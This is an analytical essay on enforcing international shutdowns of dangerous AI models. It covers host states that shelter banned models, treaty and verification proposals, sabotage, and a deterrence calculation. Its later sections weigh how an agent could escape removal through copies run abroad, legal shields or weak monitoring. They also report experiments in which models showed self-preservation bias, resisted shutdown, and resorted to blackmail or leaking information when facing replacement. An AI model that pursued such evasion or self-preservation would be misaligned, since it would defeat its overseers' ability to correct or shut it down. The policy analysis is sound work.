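States could apply the same idea to AI at the point where a foreign service reaches their customers. They could require every model on sale to pass the same tests, wherever it runs, and make app stores, payment companies and cloud marketplaces drop those that fail. The Dutch threat to Clearview's business partners was a step in this direction. AI services are harder to inspect than ships, however, because a surveyor can board a ship and examine its hull, while someone testing a remote service sees only its answers. The operator could also swap in a different model after the test. EU rules adopted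 in July 2026 provide for access to models during evaluations, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026), but a host with no interest in European customers could refuse. A model that serves only its host's own agencies would avoid inspection entirely, as tankers do when they stay away from strict ports.

### A legal form for an AI agent

A friendly state could give a banned model legal protection as well as tolerating it. *The Fugitive Model*, an essay by Global Drafts, imagines countries competing for investment by letting autonomous agents own property and make contracts. Switching off such an agent from abroad could then cause a diplomatic incident, because the shutdown order "collides with a property right". The essay is speculative and acknowledges that no state has done this. It argues that existing law offers a starting point, since Spain and Britain both recognise arrangements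 that can act in some ways without being legal persons. In 2025, Britain's Law Commission raised legal personality for AI as a radical way to deal with harms for which no one is liable, but noted that current systems might not justify it.

A company or trust in the host state might own the weights and pay for the chips, and its rules might require its managers to follow the agent's instructions. If another government demanded a shutdown, the owner could ask the local courts to protect its property.

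A foreign company's ownership of a model would protect it from shutdown less than it seems to. Developers already own their models, and property rights don't stop governments from seizing smuggled goods or recalling dangerous cars. An owner can usually demand a fair procedure and sometimes compensation, but rarely a permanent right to keep a dangerous thing in use. Courts in the state that ordered the shutdown need not let a foreign company's rights override a domestic safety order. In the host state, the claim would succeed only as far as local law allowed, and a government that wanted to cooperate could change the law.

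The new form might matter more if the developer agreed to the shutdown. In June only Anthropic could fight for Fable 5, and it chose to negotiate. A separate owner would have no other products or government relations to protect, and could go to court to keep the model running after the developer had given up. That could delay a shutdown by months, which is a large part of a leading model's useful life.

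It would also make the agent easier to find. To own anything through a company, the agent would need a registered address, a bank account and probably human directors, and a foreign government could sanction all of these. An agent trying to avoid shutdown might be safer as an unlabelled copy on somebody's server.

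## Agreements that would make a shutdown hold, and how to check them

No treaty obliges a state to stop running an AI model because another state has shut it down. Other states can use sanctions or blacklists to punish a state that hosts the model, but they first have to show that the model is dangerous and that the host is still running it. A shutdown agreement would settle in advance how to show both. It would need a trigger, a body to decide whether the trigger has been met, a duty not to host or supply the model, a rule for military copies, a deadline, and consequences for states that don't join.

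Researchers have proposed several AI treaties. Most aim to control the training of new models, but some of their provisions would also suit a shutdown agreement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its developers and data centres to an agreed minimum standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty that would require audits of the largest models and their developers.

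The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to large training runs.

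| Proposal | What brings a model under the rules | Who acts | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Training with more than a set amount of computing | National regulators in certified countries | Unlicensed development, release and hosting |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training with more than a set amount of computing | A network of national AI safety institutes | Development |
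| Scher and colleagues | Training with more than a set amount of computing, with a ban above a higher limit | A US–Chinese council and a technical body under it | Training runs, and the use of chips that inspectors cannot check |

A power to pause development does not stop anyone from running a finished model. Scher and colleagues' draft is severe, but it has no article requiring the deletion of an existing model.

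### Agreeing on what counts as danger

Scholefield and colleagues found that the computing thresholds in treaty proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Computing is a convenient measure because it depends on physical chips that only a few companies make. But two models made with the same amount of computing can behave differently, and one may have deceived its operators, so a shutdown agreement needs evidence of what the model does.

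Tests can supply some of that evidence, though a reluctant host would find plenty to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues point out that rewording a test's questions can considerably change its result, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether a model really helps novices.

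Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the state ordering the shutdown must prove that the model is dangerous, a host that doubts the danger can keep running it while experts argue, whereas the model stays off in the meantime if the developer must prove it is safe. An agreement could require modest evidence to suspend a model for a few weeks and much stronger evidence to keep it off permanently, because a mistaken suspension does limited harm but a mistaken deletion can't be undone.

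A vague trigger might be worse than a badly chosen one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money together to avert a climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed because each player expected the others to hold back, even though everybody wanted to avoid the catastrophe. States that were unsure whether a model had met the trigger might likewise expect other states to keep their copies, and so keep their own.

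### Who decides, and how fast

Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, national regulators deal with companies directly and can act quickly. But each country judges the models within its own borders, as host countries do now. The international organisation judges whether each country regulates properly, which takes longer.

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council decides by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. Either could therefore block a decision against its own models, as it can with its veto in the Security Council. The two countries might not join without this power. Trager and colleagues observe that the nuclear powers at least agreed that nobody else should have nuclear weapons, whereas powerful states have no such common interest in AI.

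One provision in the draft would suit a shutdown better. When delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change certain limits immediately, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If that official could also suspend a model for thirty days, governments would have time to run tests before the two powers had to agree on anything. The June suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so thirty days could be enough time for a repair.

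A shutdown deadline has to allow for how people use the model. Anthropic took Fable 5 off the public internet in one evening, while the Pentagon missed a 180-day deadline to remove Claude. An agreement might give publicly available services 24 hours and allow longer for particular systems, such as hospital software, if the operator disconnects them from the internet. Without such exceptions, hosts would have a credible excuse for ignoring the deadline altogether.

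Governments could decide much of this before an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared definitions, regular exercises and better coordination across borders.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans in advance. Each plan would specify what the organisation will do in a given event, and how much money and staff it has committed. A cloud company might promise to stop serving a model within a day if the developer's home regulator suspends it. The company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act.

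The registry could start without a treaty and would let governments see where their plans conflict. It would be most useful for awkward cases, such as one Mengesha describes in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems without becoming more capable. Some governments might treat that as an emergency and others as a bug. But a state that intended to shelter the model would either file nothing or file a plan it did not mean to follow.

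### A duty not to host or supply

Trager and colleagues propose licensing rules that come close to a duty not to host. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need a licence and could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. If a country withdrew a model's licence, large data centres in that country would have to stop hosting it. Those in other certified countries would have to do the same only if the common standard required it.

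Trager and colleagues describe how groups of states that control exports of missile and chemical technology share information about sensitive sales. Under a "no undercut" policy, a buyer that one member has refused cannot simply go to another. A similar rule for AI would bar any member from hosting a model that another had shut down, at least until the two had consulted.

A government could also abuse such a rule by shutting down a foreign competitor's product at home and expecting everyone else to follow. Members might therefore agree to honour only orders from the model's home state, or only orders that the deciding body had confirmed. The first restriction would have allowed the American order against Fable 5 but not Italy's action against DeepSeek.

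The duty would have to cover more than data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids members to assist banned research by funding it, hosting it, teaching it or providing chips for it. They made the list this long to stop a company in one country from evading the ban by hiring somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. The operator of a banned model could divide the work across countries in the same way, so a shutdown agreement would need a similarly long list.

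### Military copies

The AI Act exempts military systems, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across the countries it covered. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so when no rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

Trager and colleagues leave out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect progress on those to be slower. That makes sense if the aim is to get any agreement, but it would leave hosts the same loophole as the AI Act's exemption.

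Scher and colleagues include military data centres in their proposed agreement but allow less intrusive checks there, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. They admit that some members may find this unequal treatment unfair. The arrangement also puts the weakest checks where governments have the most reason to hide a copy of a model.

A state that orders a model shut down should at least have to apply the order to its own forces, or rivals would dismiss it as a bid for advantage. If researchers needed a copy of the model to study, two rival states could guard it together, so that neither could start it alone. Neither state could prove that it had no other copy, but guarding this one together visibly would make the order easier to accept.

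### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, also had to deal with havens, because factories could move to countries that still allowed the chemicals to be made. The treaty therefore banned members from buying the chemicals from non-members, and later from selling to them. Members also stopped importing goods from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape these bans by showing that it respected the treaty's limits. Richer members helped pay poorer members' costs. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

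The trade bans hurt an outsider more as membership grew. The host in the earlier example came out 5 ahead by sheltering a banned model. Suppose that each member of an agreement costs it 0.4 by refusing to trade in chips and AI services. Twelve members cost the host 4.8, and it still shelters the model. Thirteen cost it 5.2, and it does better to refuse. (In reality one large market would count for more than several small ones.)

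The early members still need a reason to go first. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, likewise suggests that a few major countries could start and let trade pressure bring in the rest.

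Members may also be reluctant to punish a trading partner. Trager and colleagues would make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that failed to impose them would risk losing its own certificate. States would then enforce the restrictions by default and would have to coordinate to stop enforcement. But if one large market left, others could follow.

Trager and colleagues propose banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, but the ban would be hard to enforce. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them in a factory, and decided it was impractical. Customs officers would find it even harder to determine which AI model helped design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder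 to control than physical products.

Chips would be a better source of leverage over non-members. In their draft, Scher and colleagues assume that members will refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Only a few companies supply these products. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only source of a machine essential to making them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. If the governments of the countries where those companies are based joined the agreement, they could deny a non-member most new chips, although China is building its own supply chain.

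A refusal to sell new chips would discourage a country that hoped to build an AI industry, but a host that wanted only to keep one model running could do so on its existing chips until they wore out.

### Registering copies and witnessing their deletion

An agreement could start by requiring a register of who holds copies of the weights and on which machines. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If a developer's logs show that it sent the weights to five data centres and only four have registered a copy, inspectors can check the fifth. They would miss any copy that appeared in neither the logs nor the register. A host could also disguise its copy by changing a single weight, which would give the file a new fingerprint with no noticeable effect on the model.

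Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, because inspectors must first know about all of them. They find it promising to secure the weights so that they never leave a particular data centre, and to watch that data centre closely. This has to begin before the model is widely used. A developer could give a fairly credible account of every copy if it had guarded the weights from the start, but not if it had shared them with a dozen partners.

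Inspectors who watched a technician shred a drive containing the model's weights would know only that this drive no longer held them; other copies could still exist. Scher and colleagues' draft takes a similar approach to chips, counting even broken ones as working until officials certify their destruction. That makes more sense for chips, because each one destroyed reduces the world's supply.

The witnesses would also need to know that the file was the real model, not a decoy. Scher and Thiergart address a related problem, how to confirm that testers are examining the same model that customers use. They suggest running the model in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The chip then confirms which weights it has loaded. Inspectors could compare those weights with the file before it is deleted. Current chips may not withstand tampering by a capable state,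 so the comparison would be more convincing between allies than between rivals.

Encryption could make deletion more complete. If a developer had only ever stored the weights encrypted, destroying the key would make every stored copy useless at once, including forgotten backups. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone with control of the machine might copy them then.

### Finding the chips

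Many verification proposals focus on hardware because a hidden copy of a model does no harm until somebody runs it, and running it takes chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move its chips to declared sites. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

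The draft sets target dates for finding clusters of different sizes. The power figures in the table below count only the chips, at 700 watts each. The numbers of users are based on the earlier assumption that an eight-chip server can serve 200 people at once.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power for the chips | People served at once | Target date for registering the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.5 million | Day 1 |
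| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 250,000 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 25,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 2,500 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 400 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | None; a large model does not fit | Never |

The largest sites need their own power lines and give off heat that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. To find small clusters, inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and monitoring of the black market. Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable, and the draft's commentary estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

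This is why a popular service is much easier to detect than a stored copy. Anyone offering a banned model to a million people needs a site near the top of the table and a way for customers to find and pay for the service, while a stored copy uses no electricity and has no customers. An agreement could therefore miss hidden copies but still prevent mass use fairly reliably, which may be enough unless a single copy could do serious damage.

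Chips might also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the delay limits how far it can be from each server. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. That could show that a chip sold to a firm in France was still somewhere in western Europe.

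The chip signs its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place, and the real chip can then be anywhere. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could resist attacks by a capable state. Even a genuine reply gives only the chip's location, so inspectors still have to find out what the chip is running.

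### Seeing what the chips run

Scher and Thiergart point out that today's technology is enough for inspectors to visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Such visits would show whether declared chips had stayed in place, but not which model was running on them.

Scher and colleagues' draft allows up to 20 surprise visits a year, known as challenge inspections, to undeclared sites in each country. The council's two members, the United States and China, must both agree to each inspection, so either could refuse one on its own territory. Each country would also use its own intelligence services to help catch cheating, but they would have no right to enter the sites.

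The host must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. These terms suit chips, which have to be physically removed, but a host could send the weights abroad over the internet and wipe the machines before inspectors enter.

Several methods could reveal what a chip has been doing. A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample and compare the results, which would expose a false log. Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that both sides would need a computer they trusted not to leak secrets. Power use alone probably reveals too little if the operator is trying to hide something. A secure extra processor attached to each chip could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years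 and then fit it to existing chips. If the snapshots worked, they would be the most direct way to detect a banned model, because its weights have to be in memory while it runs.

Another method they find promising, slowing the connections between groups of chips, would not help with a shutdown. Training across many chips requires passing enormous amounts of data between them, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but connect the group to the outside through a very slow link. The group could then run a model that answers questions but could not join a large training run. A host that shelters a banned model only wants it to answer questions, so the restriction would hardly affect that host.

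Most of this research is about preventing new models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking how people use existing ones is much harder. Their draft relies on preventing anyone from training dangerous models. Stopping a model after it has been trained would require closer monitoring of ordinary data centres, including those that handle medical records and company secrets, and many governments would object.

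Small clusters would escape even a strict agreement. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run a model the size of R1, at 671 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, slightly too little for R1 but enough for a compressed version. Models that run on a laptop would escape any limit that governments could realistically enforce.

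A register of copies would also be pointless for open-weight models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing than the draft would allow, and many of these could be downloaded. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot prevent people from using them. They would instead limit further training to a tenth of the computing allowed for a new model. That could stop an old model from getting much more capable, but someone could still cheaply remove its safeguards.

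People may be better than machines at detecting these models and secret government projects. An engineer who knows about a hidden copy can report it whatever the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues' draft would protect such informants from retaliation and have members offer them and their families asylum. Informants are unlikely to find every copy, but a host would have to worry that any of its employees might report it.

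### Forcing a host to stop

If trade pressure fails, other states could try to disable the model or the chips it runs on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can already deter each other this way. If one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no country should expect to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

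Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures. A state would begin by spying on the rival project and then interfere secretly, perhaps by having an insider corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or electricity. Bombing would come later, and wider hostilities last. They want each side to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They doubt that a treaty without verification or the threat of force could achieve as much.

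A sheltered model would be a poor target for this strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with huge projects to train new models, which take months and need conspicuous data centres. They want inspections partly so that attackers can spare data centres that only provide AI services, and a host's data centre would look like one of those. Attacking one server would leave any other copies intact, and stealing the weights, one of the measures on their ladder, would create a new copy.

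One advantage of sabotage is that a delay matters more for a leading AI model than for a nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but the programme survived, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Enriched uranium stays useful for decades, but a leading AI model loses its value much sooner, so repeated attacks that kept it offline for most of a year would achieve much of what the shutdown was for.

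Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. States would need to see each other's projects clearly and have a reliable way to damage them, and they could lose both abilities if AI came to need fewer chips. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence services. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this strategy as high. A host with nuclear weapons would be especially dangerous to attack, and few models would justify the attack.

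Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and would prefer an agreement, but MIRI's draft treaty also ultimately relies on force. Members could use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes against anyone building superintelligence, normally after sanctions and other measures had failed. Members that used force would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore mostly about whether states should agree on rules and inspections first. Both proposals direct force at those who build superintelligence, so it might not apply to a state that only kept running a banned older model.

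States could also build enforcement into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. Suppliers could then disable a host's chips without attacking anyone. But this would also stop everything else running on those chips, and European politicians were already complaining of an American "kill switch" after the June order. Countries would be more likely to accept such chips if the power were mutual, so that China could switch off American clusters and the United States could switch off Chinese ones, but neither government has shown any sign of wanting that.

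### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Other governments could learn from the alerts that a model had misbehaved, perhaps early enough to stop it too. But the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

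UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked on 23 November for a global AI framework within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). An independent body might one day be able to confirm that a model was dangerous, but for now his appeal binds nobody.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, which were both missing from Paris, so the compact could reach them. But a state could promise to keep its own AI systems under human control and still run a model that another state had shut down, if it believed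 it could control the model better.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing his company's figures and offering to work together. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

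Any measure they chose would assess how capable a model was, not whether it had deceived anyone. The limits would also apply only to models a company builds, so a company could comply with every limit and still host a model that another country had shut down.

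## How shelter changes an AI system's reasons to behave

How much a willing host weakens the threat of shutdown depends on both governments and the agent. A copy running abroad helps an agent only if the agent has some use for it.

### A deterrence calculation

A simple calculation shows how the weaknesses of the threat combine. Its numbers are invented, like those for the host's decision. Suppose an agent gains *G* from misconduct if it gets away with it, and loses *L* if humans remove it for good. Removal here means that the model no longer runs anywhere, either because every holder has deleted the weights or because the remaining copies stay locked away. If *p* is the chance of removal, misconduct is worth on average

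(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

The agent does better to behave when this is negative, which happens when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 9, the threshold is 0.10, so the threat works if the agent thinks humans have more than a 10 per cent chance of removing it.

To remove the agent, humans must detect the misconduct, the ordering state must go through with the shutdown, and no host may run a copy. Call the chance of detection *d*, the chance that the state acts *r*, and the chance that at least one host runs a copy *h*. Then

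*p* = *d* × *r* × (1 − *h*).

With *n* possible hosts, each willing with an independent chance *q*,

*h* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The table sets *d* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.05.

| Possible hosts *n* | Chance that the state acts *r* | Chance that no host runs a copy | Chance of removal *p* | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.086 | No |
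| 10 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.096 | No |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.034 | No |

With thirty possible hosts, the threat fails even if each is 95 per cent likely to refuse. With ten, it works unless the ordering state is reluctant. The Pentagon's seven months with Claude suggest that *r* may be well below 1 for a model in military use. But no government has yet had to decide whether to remove a model for its own misconduct, so an agent would have no record from which to estimate *r*.

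The two weaknesses also reinforce each other. A government that expects a rival to run the model anyway gains less by giving it up, so a high *h* tends to lower *r*.

Detection may be the weakest factor. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies theories of crime to 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules. It notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the training or test runs behind two of the cases OpenAI reported. If *d* were 0.2, *p* would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 even with no willing hosts, which is right at the threshold. The chance of detection may differ from coverage, because an agent that misbehaves repeatedly is more likely to turn up in a sample. Still, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.8 would quadruple *p*, nearly as large an improvement as eliminating all thirty hosts.

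### Hosts that follow each other

The thirty-host result depends on each country deciding independently. If the thirty instead form three blocs of ten, and each bloc follows a leader with a 5 per cent chance of sheltering the model, there are only three independent decisions. *h* then falls from 0.79 to 0.14, and *p* rises to 0.34.

The average can also hide one very willing country. A single host with a 75 per cent chance of running the model weakens the shutdown threat as much as 27 hosts with a 5 per cent chance each. An agent weighing its prospects would therefore care most about the most likely host, perhaps a country that has no comparable model and is a rival of the state that ordered the shutdown.

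Good intentions among the hosts would not solve the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some step alone. If they all follow their own judgement, someone takes the step more often than would be best. Running a banned model is such a step. If thirty governments honestly estimate the danger and make different mistakes, the one that underestimates it most may run the model, whatever the others conclude.

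### Whether a copy is any use to the agent

So far the calculation has counted every sheltered copy as an escape, but the agent may not. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna takes the blame for both. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If the twins are content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both to deter them.

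Copies of a model could resemble either pair. If an agent only wants some result to come about, a copy abroad with the same goal can keep pursuing it, so shelter weakens the threat of shutdown. But an agent may want to be the one who achieves the result, as a climber wants to reach the summit herself, not have a friend reach it for her. Philosophers call such a goal indexical. An agent with an indexical goal would lose nearly as much from a shutdown whether or not a copy survived.

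Preserving the weights may also not be enough to preserve the agent. Arbel and colleagues point out that whatever has the goal may include memories, instructions and other agents working alongside it, and a host that obtained only the weights would get none of these. DeBardeleben similarly observes that the continuity of present systems usually comes from the software around the model. Such an agent has little to gain from shelter, but also little to lose from permanent shutdown, because it would have ended with its task anyway.

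Some evidence suggests that the existence of other copies affects models' behaviour. In their shutdown experiments, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues sometimes told a model that the computer held its only copy and that it would never run again. According to Arbel and colleagues, this increased resistance in the models that had already shown some. The effect was smaller than that of changing other instructions, and the models may have been reacting to the more dramatic prompt rather than to the information about copies.

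If the effect is real, developers face a dilemma, because an agent that knows a copy will survive has less reason either to fight a shutdown or to fear one. Anthropic says it keeps the weights of its retired models partly to reduce shutdown-avoiding behaviour. The same policy might make an agent less afraid of being caught, particularly if it expected someone to run the weights again. *Model weight preservation*, a newsletter post, calls the policy a welcome precedent that probably does little directly. Arbel and colleagues give a reason for such doubts, since the promise to keep the weights reassures an agent only if what the company keeps shares the agent's goals.

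### Whether the goals survive retraining

A host would probably retrain a model that had deceived its previous operators. The copy would then keep running with different goals, and the original agent would have gained little. If the goals survive a move abroad with chance *s*, the formula becomes

*p* = *d* × *r* × (1 − *s* × *h*).

With thirty hosts and *s* at 0.3, *p* rises from 0.086 to about 0.31, and the threat works again. With these numbers, shelter makes the threat fail only if the agent is more than about 95 per cent confident that its goals would survive. The ordering state's reluctance is then the greater weakness, because retraining abroad cannot make up for a government that does not act.

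The value of *s* is a guess. Training can change how a model talks about its own survival. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on short answers in which an AI argued that its continued operation was worth preserving. They then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, with another model talking to the trained one for up to eight turns. The trained behaviour carried over. In one conversation, the model argued clearly for its survival but neither refused nor deceived anyone.

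Those researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to change, but a host would first have to discover the banned model's goals. A model that had hidden its goals from its developer might hide them from the host too. The host might also retrain the model as little as possible, to avoid damaging the skills it wanted to use. An agent that expected a careless or hurried host would estimate *s* at well above 0.3.

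### Why modest goals lower the threshold

The values of 1 and 9 describe an agent that already does quite well by behaving. Suppose it gets 9 that way, and the most it could ever get is worth 10 to it. It then gains 1 from successful misconduct and loses 9 if it is removed. If its wants are more modest and it gets 9.9 by behaving, *G* is 0.1, *L* is 9.9 and the threshold falls to 0.01. The threat then works even with thirty hosts and a reluctant government, since *p* is still 0.034.

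An agent with boundless ambitions is much harder to deter. If it gets 9 by behaving but could get 900 by seizing power, *G* is 891 and the threshold is 0.99. Even if no host existed and the government was certain to act, the agent would still try to seize power, because the monitors would catch it with a probability of only 0.8. Shelter therefore makes the most difference for agents between these extremes.

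Short-term goals are a special case. If an agent wants only to finish a job today, a copy that starts up abroad next month is useless to it. But it also loses nothing if it is shut down next month, so *L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1. The threat of shutdown deters such an agent only if it expects humans to stop it before it finishes, which requires quick detection and a quick decision. A government that needed months to replace a model could not make that threat credible.

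Thompson gives another reason to be careful about giving AIs short-term preferences. Some researchers favour such preferences because an AI that cares little about the future has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. In his model, an impatient AI too strong for any government to punish takes everything from people at once, while a patient one takes less because ruined people would produce less for it to take later. The AI best suited to deterrence would want little and care about the long term.

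### Experiments on threatened replacement

The formula assumes that an AI system treats removal as a loss and adjusts its behavior accordingly. Researchers have looked for signs of this by telling models that they will be replaced.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once as the system in service and once as its proposed replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent judge would give the same answer. The researchers counted how often a model voted to keep the old system when playing the old system, but to install the new one when playing the new one.

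Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rates ran from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4. Models often cited switching costs when playing the old system but dismissed them when playing the new one. The inconsistency shrank as the new system's advantage grew. It also shrank when models had more time to reason, though some of them may have recognised the test. A low rate is not always a sign of good judgement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed to be replaced by some weaker competitors.

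In one variation, the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and the rate for one Qwen model fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. For a version that reasons at length, the rate fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but that version's results had varied by about 15 points between runs, so this drop may be partly noise. In Anthropic's tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 similarly argued for its survival especially when its replacement did not share its values. If models treat an altered successor as a partial continuation of themselves, they might still value a copy that a host had retrained, and the earlier estimate of 0.3 would be too low.

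These results do not show whether a threat would deter a model. The models were playing assigned roles, and nothing they did could cause or prevent their replacement. In one variation, the old system was a known security risk, more likely than the new one to write malicious code. Six models still showed the inconsistency in 31 to 78 per cent of cases. This variation is closer to removal for a fault, but the models had not chosen the fault and could not avoid removal by correcting it.

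Other models besides Claude Opus 4 also misbehaved when they faced replacement. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in simulated companies. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked information, though they too may have had no safe way out.

It is also unclear whether the models care about surviving. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the many human texts in which people plead for their lives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model had to choose between continuing and stopping. The paper counts a choice to continue as shutdown avoidance but does not claim that this demonstrates a motive.

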